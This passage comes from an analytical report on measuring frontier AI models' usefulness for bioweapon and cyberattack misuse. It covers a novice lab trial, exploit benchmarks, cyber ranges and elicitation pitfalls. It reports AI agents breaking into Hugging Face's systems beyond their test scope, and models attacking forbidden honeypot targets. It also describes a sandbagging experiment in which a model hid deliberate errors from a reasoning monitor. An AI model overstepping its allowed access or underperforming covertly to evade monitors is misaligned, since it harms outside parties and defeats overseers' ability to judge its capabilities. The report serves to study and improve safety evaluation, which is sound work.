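The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and received newer models as the companies released them during the trial. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using such models.

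Five tasks together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus, using a harmless one as a stand-in. In the first, participants had to handle small volumes of liquid. In the next three, which formed the core sequence, they had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. The last was a measurement task.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

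Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any single task among all participants.

The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers made several such comparisons, so one significant result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made only one. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than those without.

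Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after the liquid-handling exercise into 22 stages. For 21 of the 22, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the group with models. Models seem to have helped people get started and move further along, even though few people in either group finished.

The participants' records help explain why. The models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the other group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Their belief that the models were helping declined between the second and eighth weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Video may be better than text for learning skills such as judging by eye whether cells are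 healthy.

### What the null result excludes

A null result, one that doesn't show an effect, can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect it. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks proved much harder than they expected, and with only nine successes in total, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate improvement.

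The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. So if models had made people almost twice as likely to finish, a trial like this would probably have missed it.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that completion rates were low, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. The table gives each result as the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

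| What they estimated | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core sequence, direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing the core sequence, combined analysis | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, combined analysis | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The interval in the last row is a credible interval, which means that if the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio for a typical task lies between 0.74 and 2.62. That range includes a slight hindrance, no effect and a doubling. The analysis puts the probability of some improvement at 85.5%. It also indicates that a tripling or more is unlikely for novices and AI models like those in the trial.

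In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would finish without models and 27% with them. They clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, since four successes among 77 people make a true completion rate of 27% very implausible. They may or may not have overestimated how much difference a model makes, because the ratio of their two predictions, 2.25, lies within all three intervals.

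The estimate for a typical task also can't simply be applied to a whole project. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would become 2.9 times as likely. Yet the combined analysis gives a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence. One likely reason is that the tasks aren't independent. Someone who can do the hardest one can probably do the others, so help with an easier task may not change who finishes. Similarly, in the hospital example, better deceptive emails hardly affected the whole attack.

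Even a ratio of 1.32 might matter, because it would mean 87 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 66. Whether that counts as "meaningful" assistance under OpenAI's threshold depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success could do, and a laboratory trial can't measure either.

### Do high scores show real danger?

People disagree about which evidence should count for more. Those who see the benchmark results as a warning point out that developers and researchers chose these tests because they seemed relevant to danger. Troubleshooting was supposed to be hard for models because much of it depends on experience that scientists rarely write down. Models now beat specialists at it, so calling the tests unrealistic can look like changing the standard after models have met it.

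Critics answer that passing a test can be uninformative even if failing it is useful evidence. Hong and colleagues, citing a 2025 analysis by Ho and Berg, note that biology benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill or whether someone could carry out a procedure in practice. Their own trial is the best support for this view. They chose the AI models partly for their strong benchmark scores, but the models had no clear effect on how many novices finished.

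The trial's completion rates probably overstate how often most novices would succeed outside it, which strengthens the critics' case. The trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and every necessary material, simplified some of the work, and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to manage without this help, and would also need the intent to cause harm.

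The best reply to the critics is that the trial suggests some hands-on skills are easier to acquire than experts believed. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult for people without a mentor, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it. This weakens the argument that the need for hands-on skill will reliably stop novices. It also helps the critics in one respect, because the model doesn't add the risk that comes from skills people can learn from online videos.

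Another problem for the critics is that the trial began well before GPT-6.2, with older AI models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results to estimate the worst case at the frontier, because models, tools and people's skill at using them will all improve. For instance, they observed models giving novices incorrect sequences, a failure that a better model might avoid.

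Critics can reply that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so better advice might not have helped much either. But this comparison wasn't randomized, and struggling participants may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. A new trial with current models, more participants and more time would be far better evidence than either argument.

Such a trial would still leave out trained scientists, who matter most for the Critical level. They can ask precise questions, reject bad answers and do the practical work themselves. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why other studies have found AI systems helpful to trained researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes a peaceful example. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets in laboratory tests. Specialized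 models helped supply the sequences and select candidates, so the result was not due to GPT-6.2 alone. But it shows that a model's designs can work in the laboratory when skilled people carry them out, which a trial with novices could not have detected.

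## How is a model's usefulness for cyberattacks measured?

Cyber tests can come much closer to actual misuse than biology tests can, because evaluators can ask a model to break into a real web browser running on a computer they own, but can't ask it to help make a real biological weapon. Cyber tests range from short puzzles to attacks on simulated company networks that take a model many hours.

### From puzzles to company networks

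The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. Evaluators hide a string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or computer, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Grading is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. But every puzzle has a planted flaw that can be found, whereas real software may have no usable flaw, so the puzzles are useful mainly for ruling out dangerous abilities. OpenAI used a set of them, along with a test called CVE-Bench, to assess whether models had reached its High level in cybersecurity. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that it has since retired both because newer models scored at or near the maximum.

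Harder tests use known flaws in real software. The model has to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw, for instance, to run the attacker's commands on someone else's computer. A benchmark called ExploitGym has 869 of these challenges, covering ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and scores only if it gains control of a separate target computer. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

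ExploitBench, which has 41 V8 flaws, also gives marks for partial progress. A model halfway to a working exploit would score nothing on ExploitGym but about half marks on ExploitBench, so ExploitBench shows improvement earlier.

Tests on known flaws matter because many organizations are slow to install updates. In those tests, though, the model has information about where to look. Evaluators remove that advantage by giving it current software and asking it to find a zero-day, a flaw that even the software's maker doesn't know about. These tests have no answer key, so someone has to confirm that any reported flaw is real. If the model finds nothing, it may have missed a flaw, or there may have been none within reach.

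A cyber range is a simulated network of computers. The model starts at one point and has to reach a goal elsewhere, perhaps by stealing passwords, moving between machines and getting past security software. In the hospital example, a range would test whether the gang could get from one infected computer to the main servers. A model might do each step well and still fail because it loses track of what it has tried.

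### Why these tests come closer to the real act

Biology evaluators have to test models on tasks much less dangerous than the misuse they worry about. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology required GPT-6 Astra to predict mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Another required it to predict how small changes would affect a well-studied human protein. OpenAI says it is difficult to decide what score on such tasks should cause concern, and it set provisional limits partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

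In cybersecurity, evaluators can test a model on the exact task that the Critical threshold describes. An exploit that works against a browser in a laboratory will usually work against the same version of that browser elsewhere. Evaluators can check within seconds whether an exploit worked, then reset the computers and repeat the test, whereas the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks.

A laboratory copy of a browser has no security staff watching it, and the test leaves out other things an attacker needs, such as money and servers. Most cyber tests also measure the model alone. They can show that it can complete a task without help, which is alarming if the task is hard, but not how much it would help a gang that already has skilled members.

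### How OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, as High. In its July system card, OpenAI said that the GPT-5.6 models could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't, by themselves, carry out complete attacks on targets configured with extra protection. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, it had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

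A model reaches the Critical threshold by meeting either of two conditions, one about exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems and one about carrying out new attack strategies. OpenAI's summary of its September finding closely follows the first condition.

The table compares the two models on the main tests. Irregular is a security company that OpenAI brought in as an outside tester. The figures in the first two rows come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the launch, and the rest come from the system card.

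| Test | Task | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws | OpenAI | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Exploit V8 flaws disclosed in June to August 2026 | OpenAI | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code, within four attempts | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break out of software meant to contain a program | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
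| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built the version with recent flaws, which contains only 20. Astra's lower score on that version is much better evidence of its ability, and it is still more than three times the older model's score. While working on those problems, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for.

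These automated results show a large improvement, but most of them can't establish that a model is Critical because they involve flaws that were already known. OpenAI therefore had its own security experts test Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the software's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

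After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in the operating system and write an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

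OpenAI attributes its conclusion to the investigation as a whole and doesn't name a deciding result. The expert-led work probably decided the judgement, because it showed Astra doing what GPT-5.6 Sol had been rated below Critical for not doing. The benchmark scores alone could have supported a cautious "cannot rule out", as they did in August.

The rating is debatable. Two targets, a browser and an operating system, are not "many", and OpenAI withheld their names and configurations because some systems may still be unpatched. Irregular's tests covered a wider range of targets, and Astra exploited unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven "Elite" challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the result as a sharp increase in capability.

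These findings are consistent if Irregular's "fully hardened" is stricter than the framework's "hardened". That seems likely, since Astra compromised the official release of a major browser. OpenAI also treats its tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that has broken into two hardened targets with little guidance can probably break into more, so the rating looks reasonable even if the evidence doesn't show that it can break into "many".

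### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to a small group of approved customers. It rated this model Critical as well. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Most of that gain may have come from the underlying model, since the general-purpose Astra had already scored 42.4%.

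Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* also reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, which uses business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, and that, without access to the source code, it found 40.3% of the flaws in a test set. Attackers often lack their targets' source code, so the 40.3% figure may be the better guide to attacks on private systems.

ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the model flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, reproduced about three-quarters of them and helped write exploits for 948. NDTV reports that 588 of those 948 flaws were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same supporting software, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

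The bug hunt cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is less than $1,300 per exploit. The exploits give full control of a computer to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. A gang would still have to get into the hospital's network, but with these exploits it could do far more damage once inside.

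All of these scores and the Linux counts come from OpenAI alone. The number of flaws found also depends on how much computing power the company used to look for them, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair only if both models had a similar amount.

The results for the Firefox browser are better supported. OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown flaws, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity and began releasing fixes. A senior Firefox engineer confirmed that the model had found serious flaws even after earlier AI models had helped to harden the browser. The industrial security company Dragos also tested OpenAI's less restricted cyber models on a mock power plant. Dragos said that a model found two zero-days in the plant's engineering software after receiving almost no information. Dragos works with OpenAI, so its account is useful but not fully independent.

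Later in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. On the test with recent V8 flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). noze's September figure for GPT-6 Astra on the same test was 39.0%. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models can change between reports because it may test later versions of them. Both new models scored higher than either figure for GPT-6 Astra, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

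Irregular tested GPT-6.2 and again found that it could exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. No model succeeded against a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

### The UK's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests on cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six of ten in May.

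AISI describes the company in The Last Ones as small and weakly defended, and the test's designers had planted a route to the goal. A model that succeeded therefore showed it could follow a long planted route, but not that it could defeat a well-protected network.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. The designers added strong security controls and did not plant a route for the attacker. The model was told to gain administrative control of the research network but was given no hints.

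AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's streak doesn't prove that it never fails.

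Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This result is relevant to the other condition for Critical, which concerns new strategies against hardened targets. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* treats it as support for OpenAI's rating, and this support is valuable because a government body designed and ran the test.

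Zero Energy still lacks much of what protects a well-defended company:

- It had automatic security software but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond.
- AISI turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords.

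The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these. An attack that takes 15 hours gives defenders many chances to notice it, but when nobody can interrupt the model, it has little need to avoid detection. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that the model was relatively weak at evading detection. Its average success rate was 52% on evasion challenges, compared with 100% on simulated network attack challenges.

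Because of the setup error, the runs provide little evidence about getting in from outside. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test that separately in a later version.

Other differences from a real company may have made the task harder. The simulated network had no employees to deceive and no old, forgotten software to give attackers an easy way in. AISI also kept the models offline and gave them no human help. AISI says more elaborate supporting software or a bigger budget might have improved the results. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

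### When a test causes the harm

Evaluators usually switch off a model's safeguards for these tests and give the model a goal and the tools to pursue it. If the test environment isn't properly isolated, the model may attack systems outside it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym at the time, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The incident happened because OpenAI was measuring misuse risk, though it doesn't count as misuse itself, since no person intended the harm. That same month, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached outside organizations during misconfigured tests.

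OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened the isolation, network controls and monitoring around its most capable models. Its monitoring now covers all work in which Astra models use tools, and can page staff who can stop a run. OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym that runs entirely offline and doesn't let the model install extra software.

The company also began testing whether models stay within bounds. It added a tempting but forbidden target to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, a setup called a honeypot. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden target in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a similar test without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

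A model that avoids violations in 99.93% of runs can still be dangerous when a company runs many tests. If each run carried an independent 0.07% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 runs would be about 50%. The 99.93% figure may also overstate the model's caution. CyberScoop reported that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation modelled on the July incident, so the model may have learned to avoid that kind of target without becoming equally careful about others. Companies therefore still need to isolate the model during tests, even if it behaves well in a honeypot.

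Isolation can fail too. The setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more access than AISI intended, but it did no damage because the whole range was offline and AISI was separately monitoring the models' actions. Irregular also tested Astra without public internet access.

Keeping a test offline makes it safer but can make a model seem less capable than it is, because a real attacker could let the model search the web and download tools. OpenAI allowed web access in its browser and operating-system tests and relied on experts to watch what Astra did. Such monitoring is practical for two targets over a few days, but not for the hundreds of challenges in an automated benchmark.

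## When does a low score show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

A low score on a test for a dangerous capability can mean either that the model can't do the task or that the test failed to bring out an ability it has. For example, a model that fails to get past the login page of a practice hospital network may not know how, but it may also have refused, run out of time or lacked a tool that any criminal gang would have. Evaluators have to rule out these other explanations before they can say that the model lacks the capability.

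### What a rule-out test assumes

A rule-out test gives a model an easier task that anyone capable of the harmful task could also do. If the model fails, evaluators conclude that it can't do the harmful task either. That conclusion holds if the test task really is easier, if the model performed as well as it could, and if the evaluators put in at least as much effort as an attacker would, or allowed for the difference.

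OpenAI uses this reasoning in one of its tests for the Critical level in biology. The model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 altered versions of a human protein and must predict the rest. Designing something new would be harder, so OpenAI argues that a low score "may indicate limited Critical capabilities". On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, below OpenAI's provisional limit of 0.60.

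OpenAI is right to say "may", because a task can be easier overall than the harmful task and still require something the harmful task doesn't. Predicting exact measurements requires numerical precision, while someone in a laboratory could use rough suggestions and try several of them. A model could therefore predict badly and still make useful suggestions.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes a similar approach called "bottleneck assessment". If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skills holds novices back, for example, evaluators test whether the model can supply those skills. A clear failure suggests that the bottleneck would remain even if everyone had the model. But this depends on the experts having picked the right bottleneck. The alternative, simulating a large part of the attack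 from start to finish as the laboratory trial with novices did, avoids that assumption but takes far longer.

### Getting the best performance out of a model

Elicitation usually starts by accounting for refusals, because a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that lacks the knowledge. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, well below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%.

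Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasions and 6 wrong answers. OpenAI's adjustment is cautious, since the model might have got some of the 16 wrong. SecureBio's testers instead exclude refused questions, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra scores above the warning level with either method, but would have scored below it without adjustment.

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by testing a helpful-only model, one that doesn't refuse. OpenAI does this for its Critical-level biology tests because it has trained its ordinary models to refuse in many of those areas. But the helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. It scored 0.45 on a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary version, but only 0.35 on the protein test, where the ordinary version scored 0.40. The training that removes refusals may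 slightly change other abilities, or the differences may be due to chance. Taking the higher of the two scores, as OpenAI did on the protein test, is a sensible precaution.

The next step is to give the model suitable tools and enough time. For a test on predicting mutations, OpenAI supplied a programming environment, standard software for analysing DNA and several specialized biology models. Limits on time or length can greatly reduce a score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the test with recent browser flaws when it was limited to 300 turns. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI attributes this low score to the limit and reports that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

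A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to a task and controls what it sees, which actions it can take and what it can remember. On ARC-AGI-3, a general test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that relied on OpenAI's own software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure misuse risk, but the same proportional gain on a misuse test would raise a score of 40% above a limit of 60%. Evaluators who try only one harness can't tell how much higher the model might score with another.

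Evaluators should also let the model try each task more than once, since an attacker would. On SRE-Bench, one of the cyber tests, Astra solved 99.2% of tasks when allowed four attempts at each and 88.0% when allowed one. Companies should therefore report how many attempts the model was allowed.

The most demanding way to elicit a model's capabilities is to train it further on the kind of task in the test. This matters most when attackers could do the same, for example because they can download the model. OpenAI says it used prompting and supporting software where relevant in its tests of Astra. It lists further training, longer runs and different software among the methods that could elicit more capability.

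NIST asks evaluators to account for any gap between their own effort and an attacker's, but gives no formula. Evaluators can measure how quickly the score rises with effort. If doubling the time or improving the harness barely changes a low score, an attacker's extra effort may not change it much either. If the score is still rising when the evaluators stop, they should assume an attacker would get more out of the model than they did.

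Mistakes in the test can also keep scores down. SEC-Bench Pro, which tests models on finding flaws in browser software, had an automatic grader that couldn't always identify the cause of a flaw, which limited how high any model could score. OpenAI replaced that part of the grading and reported the problem to the test's maintainer. Three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI also found that it had misconfigured a medical test, and it corrected the published scores.

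### When the tested version isn't the released one

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Tests take time, so some results in a system card come from a checkpoint earlier than the version customers get. SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days of access to a version that OpenAI describes as near-final and representative.

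A low score from an early checkpoint is less reliable evidence about the released model than a high score, because later training may add a capability but seldom removes one. The final stages of training can also change how readily a model refuses requests. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals of high-risk requests after it saw that the models had become easier to manipulate. Such an adjustment probably doesn't change the underlying ability, but it can change the score on any test where refusals count.

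The developer can easily rerun automated tests on the final version. If the scores match those from the earlier checkpoint, the results of slower tests on that checkpoint probably still apply. If the scores have risen, the developer can no longer rely on the earlier checkpoint's failures and should repeat the slower tests too.

### Models that recognize a test

Elicitation assumes that the model isn't working against the evaluators, an assumption that has become harder to defend as models have become better at recognizing tests. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time in one set of tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. OpenAI then reported that GPT-6.2 Astra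 "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra", according to thezvi.

These figures aren't comparable because the tests and counting methods differ. Most come from tests of whether a model behaves well, not of what it can do. In a test of ability, recognizing the test may be harmless. Any task that involves retrieving a hidden flag is recognizably a puzzle, and a model may even do better because that implies a solution exists. The danger is that a model might recognize a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

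Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the signals inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent a suspicion of being tested. The model then mentioned tests less often and in some cases behaved worse. Anthropic didn't think the model had been trying to fool anyone, and suspected that recognizing a test reminded it of its principles. This effect could still mislead evaluators in a misuse test if it made a model more reluctant to give dangerous answers during the test than afterwards.

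OpenAI has tested whether its models can underperform without being detected. It told them to do badly on multiple-choice questions testing knowledge relevant to weapons, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A separate AI monitor then read the reasoning the models wrote before answering, looking for signs of deliberate mistakes. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which has access to more than the reasoning, caught almost none from either model.

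A fall of 16 percentage points could easily take a model from above a warning level to below it. OpenAI concludes that if a model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". But Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it could hide its ability, not that it does so without being told to. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but didn't ask it to avoid detection, the monitor caught about as many of its deliberate mistakes as when Astra didn't know about the monitor.

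Astra's other results suggest that it doesn't generally underperform on purpose when tested for dangerous abilities. It set records on SecureBio's virology tests and scored high enough in cybersecurity to become OpenAI's first Critical model. It could still have deliberately underperformed on some tests, perhaps the harder biology ones, where its scores stayed low, but a real lack of ability would produce the same scores.

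Evaluators can check whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by excluding every case in which the model mentions a test and seeing if the result changes. OpenAI did this when comparing how often Astra and Sol misbehaved in simulated coding work. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol across all cases and about 57% fewer in cases where neither model showed awareness of being tested, so the exclusion changed the result little. The method works only if models write down what they suspect. Astra often writes very little, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, it could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for Sol.

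Extra training may be a better safeguard for capability tests, because it rewards the model for correct answers and should make it harder for the model to keep deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can also look for odd patterns, such as a model answering hard questions correctly but failing easier ones on the same subject. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said developers might increasingly need to consider capabilities that undermine the tests, and by September 2026 OpenAI was measuring them.

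### When the training data contains the answers

Unlike sandbagging, contamination tends to raise scores, because a model that saw the answers in training may do well on a task it couldn't otherwise do. When a test is meant to rule out a capability, contamination therefore causes false alarms more often than false reassurance. Failure on questions whose answers the model may have seen is stronger evidence of inability than failure on new questions.

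Contamination is still harmful because it makes good tests useless early and hides real differences between models. In the clearest recent case, Astra scored 100% on the original version of ExploitBench but 39.0% on the version with flaws disclosed after its training data ended. OpenAI confirmed both figures in its launch announcement. In one of the original tasks, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, well-known flaw and used that instead.

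The 61-point fall can't all be attributed to memorized answers. The original test combines the model's progress across five attempts at each flaw, while the new one seems to count only complete success. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 new flaws may not allow a complete attack under the test's conditions, so nobody knows the highest possible score. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell even further, from 78.5% to 11.5%. The new test is therefore probably much harder, though Sol may have seen some of the old flaws too.

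Tests built from recent events work well in cybersecurity, where new flaws appear constantly, but they soon become outdated. Biology evaluators rely more on unpublished material. For one troubleshooting test, scientists wrote out procedures from their own laboratories and had to change several steps in any procedure adapted from a publication. OpenAI left the best-studied variants out of the protein test because a model might have read about them.

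Questions can also accidentally give away their answers. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins would attach to a target, without being told that only one would. Some checkpoints inferred this from a software label containing "single_true", which is part of the reason OpenAI has retired the test. Astra's final score was 0%, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. If a correct answer meant picking the one right protein, random guessing would have scored 20%. Astra may have been choosing several proteins or none, so its score is a poor measure of its biology knowledge.

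### How many failures are enough?

Even if a test is fair and the model performs at its full ability, a few failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. So an evaluator who has seen ten failures in ten attempts can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 26%.

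That limit is roughly three divided by the number of failures, so the evaluator needs about 60 failures in a row to bring it down to 5%. The last column of the table gives the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts if the true success rate were at the limit.

| Failures in a row, no success | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Attacker's chance with 100 attempts at that rate |
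|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

To rule out success by a persistent attacker, an evaluator therefore needs to run many more attempts than the attacker would make. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts. A 60-attempt test would have a 55% chance of producing no successes, while an attacker who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK's hardened practice network cost $168. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, which an organized gang could afford. A 1% success rate isn't low if one success could shut down a hospital.

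Retrying is much less useful for some other harms. An attacker can usually see at once whether a break-in worked, but a failed biological experiment takes weeks and uses up materials, and a novice may not be able to tell whether it failed. Sixty failures by a model are therefore more reassuring if the task needs laboratory work after every attempt than if a computer can repeat it overnight.

Real attempts aren't independent either. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had the same independent chance of success on every task and every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. Evidently, it could not solve some tasks however often it tried. Retrying can therefore help an attacker less than the table implies, but only if the attacker's target is one that the model always fails on.

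This is why evaluators need a variety of targets as well as repeated attempts. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. If those seven are a random sample of similar targets, Astra could still be able to solve up to 35% of such targets, no matter how many times Irregular ran it on each challenge. For GPT-6.2, which solved none of the 15 hardest challenges, the limit is 18%.

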